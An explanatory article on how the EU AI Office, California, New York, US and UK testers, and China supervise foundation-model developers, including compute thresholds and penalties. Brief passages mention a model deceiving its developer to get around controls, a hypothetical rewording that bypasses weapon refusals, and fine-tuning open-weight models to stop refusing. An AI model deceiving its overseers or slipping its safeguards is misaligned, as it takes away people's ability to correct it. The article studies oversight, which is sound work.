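# How regulators monitor foundation models and hold compliance talks with their developers

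## What supervising a foundation model means, and where the idea came from

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies can adapt to many tasks and build into many products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. To supervise such a model, officials at a public authority keep in contact with its developer. They read the developer's documents, ask how it tests the model, check the answers and press for changes where they find problems. In the European Union, this is the job of the AI Office, a part of the European Commission (the EU's executive). The office does this work under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024.

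*A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the OECD's AI website, gives an example. OpenAI develops GPT-4, a European software company builds it into a tool for handling job applications, and a city buys the tool and uses it on people who apply for jobs at city hall. An applicant never deals with OpenAI and may not know that its model is involved, but a bias in GPT-4 can still affect her application.

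The AI Act has a legal term for each party, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* reproduces most of the definitions. OpenAI is the provider of the model because it develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. A company that gives its model away is also a provider. The software company is a downstream provider because it provides an AI system with a model built into it. The city, which uses the system in its own work, is a deployer. The Act's term for a foundation model is "general-purpose AI model", meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can integrate into many different systems.

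This law distinguishes models from systems. According to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) in the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. One company can therefore be the provider of both the model and the system, as OpenAI is when it puts its own model behind a chat window.

### From rules on uses to rules on models

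The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no rules for models. It followed the EU's standard approach to product safety, which starts from a product's intended purpose. A toaster's maker, for example, can test whether it toasts bread safely. The draft prohibited some uses of AI and set strict requirements for a list of high-risk uses, including hiring.

*A law for foundation models* raises three objections to this design. First, a foundation model has no intended purpose until somebody gives it one, so the draft did not cover it at all. Second, a fixed list of uses is a poor fit for a technology that keeps acquiring new ones. Third, and this seems the strongest objection, the draft placed legal duties on companies that could not carry them out. The software company in the example would have answered for flaws in GPT-4's training data and design, which it had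 no means of inspecting, and would have risked penalties of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while OpenAI would have had no obligations.

The problem became hard to ignore after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Council, in which the national governments sit, adopted its position on the draft on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. The Council's version mentioned general-purpose AI, but *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing for the negotiators by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, describes that clause as a loophole because a developer could have shed its responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The Parliament's version went further, with an Article 28b that would have placed nine duties directly on the developers of foundation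 models. These included identifying and reducing foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, testing the model for safety and cybersecurity, and writing documentation that downstream companies could use.

### Checking once, punishing later, or staying in contact

Someone has to check whether developers carry out such duties, and the timing matters. An authority can approve a product once, before sale. It can wait for harm and punish whoever caused it. Or it can supervise, which means contacting the company before anything goes wrong and staying in contact for as long as the company offers the product.

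Approval alone suits foundation models poorly because the models and their uses keep changing afterward. The Ada Lovelace Institute's briefing cites Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, who warned that products built on one version of an OpenAI model could suddenly break when OpenAI adjusted it. New faults can also appear only after a company starts using the model in a complicated setting such as a hospital or school. Punishment, by contrast, is weak because it depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to its source, and a rejected applicant at the city hall cannot trace the harm to OpenAI's training data.

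Supervision can be combined with the other two. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted both approval before sale and a form of supervision it called "supervisory examination", in which an authority continually assesses the companies it oversees. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see the Act's treatment of these models as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but they consider it an open question whether authorities can enforce the rules.

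### The Parliament's proposal of June 2023

The phrase for this task comes from the European Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library. Amendment 529 inserted an Article 56b, which lists many tasks for a new European AI Office. Points (o), (q) and (r) deal with foundation models.

Under point (o), the Office was to monitor foundation models and "organise a regular dialogue with the developers of foundation models" about their compliance and about the AI systems that use such models. Point (q) covers the same tasks in more detail, and the overlap looks like a result of hurried drafting. It would have institutionalised regular dialogue on compliance with Article 28b and on the industry's best practices for governing itself.

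Point (q) would also have opened every meeting to the national supervisory authorities, the market surveillance authorities (national bodies that check products on sale) and notified bodies (organisations that assess whether products conform with EU law), and allowed them to contribute. A developer could not have made a private agreement with a single office in Brussels. It might also have said less in front of so many people, a problem the amendment does not address.

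Point (r) concerned training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The Office was to issue guidelines on what counts as a large run, keep a record of the known large runs, and publish an annual report on the development, spread and use of foundation models, with policy options. The Office could have used the record to see which models were coming before anyone released them.

Under the amendments, this work would have gone to an independent office, separate from the Commission, with its own legal personality and adequate funding and staff. The office would have been accountable to the Parliament and the Council. Each country's supervisory authority would have had one vote on its management board, where the Commission would have had a seat but no vote. The executive director was to take no instructions from any government or other body.

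The weakness of Article 56b is that it requires the Office to talk with developers but gives it little power to make them answer. The Office can coordinate joint investigations and issue opinions, but nothing in its list of tasks allows it to demand a document, test a model or order a change. The Parliament did provide for inspections elsewhere, which the Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed.

### The argument over regulating the model

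The Ada Lovelace Institute backed the central office and most of its tasks. Its case for rules on the model rests on how faults travel. Thousands of applications may sit on one model, so an error there can spread to all of them, and no single downstream company is well placed to find it. The institute compared foundation models with the Class III medical devices of American law, as complex and partly experimental products that can do severe harm, and it concluded that developers should carry the burden of proving safety. From this it drew two demands that went beyond the Parliament's text:

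- Developers should notify the authorities when they begin a large training run, and disclose the computing power and the results of capability tests.
- An outside body should assess each foundation model before it goes on sale.

The institute also wanted no exemption for open-source models. The Parliament already agreed, since Article 28b applied to foundation models regardless of how their developers distributed them.

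A serious argument against rules of this kind is that regulators should regulate uses instead. The harm in the hiring case happens at the city hall. OpenAI cannot foresee every job, city and applicant, and the Act's own recitals acknowledge that deployers are best placed to understand how a high-risk system will work in practice. *A law for foundation models* answers that developers do know some of the risks in advance. More than 60% of websites are in English, so OpenAI could expect GPT-4 to have language biases before any customer used it. This is a good reason to make developers examine the data, test the model and document it, but not to make them judge the harm in each separate use. That task has to stay with those further down the chain.

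The essay's own complaint was about breadth. It favours rules on models, but the Parliament had borrowed a wide definition from Stanford University and then applied the same duties to every developer, large or small. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could afford to comply. A small laboratory might not, so a law meant to restrain the leaders could end up protecting them. (Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar plea for small companies and open-source projects before a US Senate subcommittee that May, and his company was one of those the essay expected to gain from heavy rules for all.)

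The essay proposed limiting the duties to "systemic foundation models", which the Commission would designate much as it designates very large online platforms (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU). It suggests possible criteria, including the money and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and the number of downloads. It also notes that nobody had yet established the criteria, and that some of these figures become available only after release.

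On this point, the adopted law is closer to the essay's position than to the institute's. All providers of general-purpose AI models have some duties, and providers of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, have more. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the transparency duties unless their models pose such a risk. Articles 88 to 94 do not require an outside assessment before a model is sold.

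### What the adopted law kept

The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Its rules for supervising providers of general-purpose AI models are in Articles 88 to 94. Set against the Parliament's text, they look like this:

| Parliament's text, June 2023 | AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of foundation models (points o and q) | Kept. The AI Office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers (Article 89). |
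| Regular dialogue with developers (o and q) | Now optional: a "structured dialogue" may precede a request for information (91), for access to a model (92) or for corrective measures (93). |
| Meetings open to national authorities and notified bodies (q) | Dropped. National market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers (88). The AI Office consults a board of member states before it evaluates a model (92). |
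| Talks about self-governance (q) | No such talks. The AI Office monitors whether providers keep to approved codes of practice (89). |
| Dialogue also covers systems built on the models (o and q) | Articles 88 to 94 concern model providers. National authorities supervise most systems. |
| Guidelines on large training runs, and a record of them (r) | No record. A threshold survives in the rules that classify models as posing systemic risk (51). |
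| Annual report on foundation models (r) | Dropped. The Commission reviews the law and the AI Office every few years (112). |
| Independent office | A function of the Commission. |

The largest loss is the requirement for regular dialogue. Under the Parliament's text, the Office "shall" carry out its tasks, which included these talks. Under the Act, it "may" open a dialogue, and each mention of dialogue is tied to a power the Commission is considering using. The law would permit a year without any talks. Only the AI Office and the provider have a right to attend, so the openness of point (q) is also lost.

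In exchange, the Commission received powers that Article 56b lacked. It can demand documents and further information (Article 91). The AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can request access to the model for that purpose, including its source code (Article 92). The Commission can also request changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market, and it can make a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk binding (Article 93). It can enforce these powers with fines. Supervisors also gained two new sources of information. Downstream providers can complain about a model's provider (Article 89), and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a risk (Article 90). Article 94 gives providers procedural rights taken from EU law on market surveillance. Developers have more reason to take optional talks seriously when officials hold these powers, so the trade was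 probably good for supervision but bad for outsiders who wanted to observe it.

The change of institution is harder to defend. The Act defines the "AI Office" as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The official reason, in *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. That is a reason for a central supervisor, but not for choosing the Commission over an independent agency, which would also have been central.

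According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has more than 125 staff in six units. One unit handles regulation and compliance, and another handles AI safety. The others include "Excellence in AI and Robotics" and "AI for Societal Good", and promoting European AI is part of the Office's mission. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, with over 1,000 staff, and expected an EU body for AI to have funding well beyond that level. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because an aviation authority has many other jobs.

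Lawmakers have since moved a little way back towards the Parliament's version. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure. It also expands the set of AI systems that the Office alone supervises to include, with exceptions, those a company builds on a model from its own corporate group. The Office therefore again supervises some products as well as the models they are built on. Under Article 112 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate the Office's powers and resources by August 2028 and report by August 2029 on whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce the Act.

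### The timetable

The Act applies in stages. The duties of general-purpose AI model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, a year after the law entered into force. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In the twelve months between, the AI Office could do little more than talk with providers. A provider whose model was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply.

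The amendments of July 2026 kept these dates but postponed the rules for high-risk uses. The start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The rules for models now apply before those for high-risk uses, which reverses the order of 2021. A company that builds a hiring tool today has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it, but the AI Office already supervises the provider of a new model inside that tool.

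## Choosing a form of supervision

The AI Act is only one way to supervise the developers of foundation models. California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Britain and the US federal government test models by agreement with the companies. China requires a developer to register a service before the public can use it.

A company can come under several forms of supervision at once. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Both also have testing agreements with the US government and headquarters in California. But the four forms differ greatly in what officials can learn about a company and what powers they have over it.

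### Statutory powers with dialogue

The EU AI Office can demand documents from developers, including the Model Reports in which signatories of the Code explain why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) says the Office's other powers depend on this one, because officials cannot judge compliance without reliable information about the model.

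Signatories also send some documents without being asked. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026), a signatory must finalize its safety framework (its general plan for assessing and reducing risks) at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must then give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days, so the Office should have the plan about a week before release.

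The Commission can back its powers over documents and models with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, above €9 billion.

This form is attractive because it gives the authority early contact with the company, backed by legal powers. Its main drawback is cost, which comes partly from duplication. Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed more than 40 laws, standards and guidelines and found that a single decision by an AI system can breach several of them at once, with a separate penalty under each. The authority also has to pay for staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The whole AI Office now has about 125.

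Within Europe, the EU has reduced duplication compared with its own earlier laws. The Commission fines model providers directly, while 27 national authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and critics have faulted some of them for thin staffing and inconsistent decisions. But duplication between Brussels and California remains. So does understaffing, which seems the more serious problem, because a large developer can afford to write another report, but the report is of little use if no official has time to read it.

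In December 2026 the Commission's powers are four months old, too new to judge by results. The clearest product of this form of supervision so far is the Code, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not signed, and under the Commission's guidelines it can expect more requests for information. Christoph takes a hint of the likely pace of enforcement from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but fined nobody in the first year.

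### Published frameworks and incident reports

California relies more on public disclosure than on inspection. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of that amount, so some models are subject to the heavier European duties but not to California's.

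Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By the time they release each new frontier model, these developers must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments.

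Developers give the state two kinds of information in confidence. A large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Any frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

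The state cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the developer's own published framework. A frontier developer with lower revenue has some of the same duties, but SB 53 sets no such penalty for breaching them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began as a different law and ended close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley sets out the final terms in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The thresholds and the framework requirement match California's, and the main differences are these:

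- A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The time starts once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot gain time by putting off its own verdict.
- The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. This office can write regulations, including ones that require more reporting.
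- Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.
- Large developers have to disclose their owners.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the negotiations also removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections from the law, though large developers will pay assessments to fund the oversight.

Laws like these are cheap to run because the state doesn't need a staff to test models. Journalists, researchers and rival companies can read the frameworks and compare them with what the developers do. California's law requires the major developers to publish their frameworks. The Legislature noted in its findings that they already did so routinely, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient.

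The obvious objection to California's law is that it compels developers only weakly. The state can fine a company with $500 million in annual revenue at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of that revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company €15 million. Developers also write the promises that the state will hold them to, which gives them a reason to promise less. The law partly addresses this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the Attorney General. These rules should discourage companies from quietly dropping promises, but they do little about a framework that was vague from the start.

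After almost a year, outsiders can read the frameworks but cannot tell how many incidents have been reported to California. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until after 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

### Voluntary testing

Government testers can see more of a model, and see it earlier, than any reader of a published framework. In the US, a small unit of the Department of Commerce does this work. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably follows from President Trump's instruction that federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,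 back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that these cover tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who got past them, whereas a refusal shows only that they worked on that attempt. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models never released to the public, according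 to an official count repeated in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Britain's AI Security Institute works in a similar way, testing models that developers agree to share. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside what is now the ministry for science and technology, and renamed it in February 2025. The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but such memoranda do not legally bind companies. Ansari classes the British approach to frontier models as "emerging" and "non-statutory".

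Neither body can require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a flaw. But the arrangement needs no new statute, and a developer can be frank with testers who cannot fine it. The developer may even give them a model without its safeguards, which it would fight to keep from an enforcement agency.

This arrangement depends on developers' goodwill, and a developer that dislikes the testers' questions can stop sharing. The usual reply is that developers have reasons to stay. Government specialists may know things about weapons that a private company does not, and a leading developer that left would have to explain why. Five large American developers have joined, which supports this reply. But the arrangement also depends on the government's goodwill, which has been less steady in the United States.

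In June 2026 Trump signed an order on the most capable models. It gives national security agencies a chance to look at models with strong hacking abilities, but no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The administration finished a framework for the tests in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had not published it by 10 September, so outsiders could not see what the companies had been asked to do.

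The centre then became somewhat less independent of the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), adds that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), describes the centre as a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The centre had announced a new director only in May.

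Meanwhile, the White House has encouraged companies to check themselves. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, as well as OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The accord could improve matters inside the companies, and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress might later write these steps into law, but for now it gives CAISSI no new power to see what the companies are doing or to stop it.

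### Registration before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 and are among the laws that Kyrychenko and colleagues compare. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt models that a company only researches or uses internally. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, mainly the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

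The filing works much like a licence, although formally the company only files documents. Officials try out the model, and the service cannot open to the public until they accept the filing. Technical guidance from 2024 shows part of what officials look for. The provider keeps one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

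Supervision continues after release. Officials can inspect a service, and the provider must then explain its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. A provider that finds its service producing illegal content must promptly stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Officials can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

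Registration has one clear advantage over the other three forms because officials can stop an unsafe service before the public uses it. It also has not prevented a large industry from growing, as the regulator counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024.

The drawback is that officials can also block political content they dislike. Article 4 of the measures requires generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power. Companies are tested with a question bank that covers both help with explosives and unwelcome answers about politics, and they need to pass on both.

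In principle, it seems that a country could require approval before a model's release without imposing a political test. Other countries license medicines and aircraft without examining anyone's opinions, and a legislature could limit the examination of AI models to a short list of dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks. But a language model produces mostly text, so an official who can hold back its release has a temptation to censor that a medicines regulator lacks. To prevent this, the country would need a closed list of grounds for refusal and a court to enforce it. The moves at CAISSI, which cannot block a release, raise a milder form of the same worry, since testers who answer to a president's staff may find it harder to report what the president would rather not hear.

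### One failure under each form

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 February 2027. In the developer's tests, the model refused to help with chemical weapons. On 1 March, its staff discover that a simple rewording of the request gets expert-level instructions. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the instructions. The developer is large, and its model is above every threshold. It has signed the EU's Code, has testing agreements in London and Washington, and offers the model to the public in the EU, the UK, the US and China.

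| | Who learns of the failure | How soon | What the authority can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | The AI Office, through an updated Model Report. It may also hear from a downstream provider or its scientific panel, or ask. | After the developer revises the report. Fixed deadlines apply only if the failure leads to a serious incident. | A repair, a restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines |
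| **California** | Perhaps nobody. A safety employee may tell the Attorney General. | No deadline, because this is probably not yet a critical safety incident. If it became one: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. | Nothing about the model. The Attorney General can sue over a broken framework or a misleading statement. |
| **New York** | Perhaps nobody | As in California, but with 72 hours in place of 15 days | Nothing about the model. Penalties as in California, but higher for repeat violations. |
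| **UK and US testing** | The testers, if they find the failure themselves or the developer tells them | Possibly before release; otherwise no deadline | Nothing |
| **China** | The Cyberspace Administration, from the developer | "Promptly", with no fixed number of days | Correction, or suspension of the service |

California's row is the surprising one, because the state wrote SB 53 with this sort of danger in mind. The cause is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Two others, theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) and loss of control over a model, count only if they lead to death or injury. The fourth requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. A model that gives weapon instructions to anyone who rewords a question fits none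 of these until somebody acts on the instructions.

Even then, the developer might not have to report a poisoning that killed three people. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so on a strict reading the poisoning would not be the "materialization" of such a risk. A court or the state might read the words more broadly. New York's definition is nearly the same, but its new office can write regulations and could perhaps ask for reports of near misses.

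The public might still find out indirectly. If repairing the model amounts to a substantial modification, the developer has to publish a new transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. The developer must also stop claiming that the model refuses such requests. The first claim was lawful because the law excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, but repeating it after 1 March would be misleading.

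The EU's weak point is that it relies on the developer's judgment. The AI Office receives an update only after the developer decides that the failure undermines its Model Report, and a company under commercial pressure may be slow to decide. If the developer had not signed the Code, the Office might learn of the problem only by asking the right question. Unlike officials in the American states, EU officials who know of a danger can act on it without waiting for an injury.

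China's duty to report is the broadest because it covers any illegal content, whether or not it causes harm. That would almost certainly include instructions for a chemical weapon and a good deal of political speech, and a regulator that receives reports of both may not treat the weapon reports as more urgent.

The testing bodies cannot require the developer to do anything, but they may be the best prepared. If they examined a version without safeguards in January, they already know how good the model's instructions are, and so how much it matters that the refusals have failed. They may also have found the rewording themselves, in which case the developer could have fixed it before release. No other body in the table is likely to know this much about the model on 1 March. The AI Office could find out, but it would first need access to the model and people able to test it.

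### Knowledge in one place, power in another

American supervision therefore separates testing from enforcement. The federal testers at CAISI cannot give orders, and California, which can sue developers, has no testers and no claim under SB 53 to CAISI's results. The state may forward incident reports to the federal government. It can also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if that standard is at least as strict, which would spare developers a second report.

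Congress has considered closing the gap with federal law. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. If the government could block models before release, this power would go further than the EU's powers to restrict and withdraw them. The draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier House draft, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would pre-empt state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the House draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The White House has urged Congress since at least March to pre-empt the states.

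Pre-emption would address the complaint about duplication, since developers would no longer face incident-reporting deadlines of 15 days in one state and 72 hours in another. Whether it would improve supervision depends on what replaces the state laws. A federal power to block models, together with CAISSI's tests, would combine knowledge and authority for the first time in the United States. Pre-emption without a replacement would leave only the voluntary agreements and the accord. SB 53 gives way by its own terms to any federal law that pre-empts it. New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless Congress acts first.

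## Finding the models in scope and collecting their documents

The AI Office usually learns about a powerful new model from the company that is training it. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or after the provider learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers have to reserve chips for a run of this size well ahead, so the notice should normally reach the Commission before the model is finished. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the notice must state the estimated number of operations and how the provider calculated it.

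The Act is aimed at models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that a model past 10²⁵ operations is one of them. A provider can argue in its notice that its model is less capable than that. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model passed the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its results on capability tests, its degree of autonomy and its number of business users. The Commission can also use designation when a provider fails to notify it of a model, but only if somebody notices the model, which is much harder when the company has said nothing.

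A lower threshold separates general-purpose models from all others. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ training operations for models that generate text, speech, images or video. The guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even at 10²⁴ operations. Providers of models between the two thresholds have duties but don't have to notify regulators, so officials have to find these models through product launches, complaints or their own questions.

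### Working out the number

A provider can estimate the operations from two figures that it knows before training starts:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training software works out a correction. That makes six. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for them only that fraction counts.)

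Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, floating-point operations, which is just below the notification threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the developer has to notify the regulator.

The developer must keep counting after this first stage, called pretraining, because the Act's recitals include later steps that improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning. If the developer of the smaller run spends another 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers, the total rises to 1.05 × 10²⁵ and exceeds the threshold.

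The guidelines also accept an estimate based on the hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. An official who knows the size of a data centre and how long the run lasted can use this method as a rough check on a provider's figure.

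### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. A software company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of job applications uses 6 × 10²⁰ operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original amount.

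Often the company can't find out how much computing the original model took, in which case the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Above the limit, the new provider has to document only its own changes and data, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model to this extent takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

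The rule is easy to apply but less firm than the FAQ implies. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes it as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment of whether the model has changed significantly. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) still counts the boundary among the Act's grey areas and suggests looking at how far a modification alters the model's behaviour.

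That suggestion has some force, because someone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold. But thousands of small companies would find it hard to apply a test of behaviour to themselves. It seems better to keep the simple rule for them and raise the problem of removable safeguards with the original provider. Under the Code of Practice, that provider's safeguards have to resist attack and suit the way it distributes the model.

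### Does 10²⁵ still pick out the right models?

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. It is imperfect mainly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how fast this happens. They used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on a single scale, which measures capability for models and difficulty for benchmarks. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

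They then had to separate the gains from better methods from the gains from larger training runs. The models in a single Llama family from Meta are built the same way and differ only in scale, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computing adds. Capability rose by 0.168 units each time computing grew by a factor of e, about 2.7. The leading models gained about 0.297 units a year more than their extra computing could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about six, so each year a developer needed about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability.

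At that rate, what took 10²⁵ operations when the Act entered into force would take 1.7 × 10²⁴ a year later and 2.8 × 10²³ after two years, far below the threshold. But the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no gain to fiftyfold a year. It rests on three Llama families. Two imply gains of four- or fivefold, and the third implies a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues regard with suspicion. Even a fourfold gain each year would reduce the figure to about 6 × 10²³ in two years.

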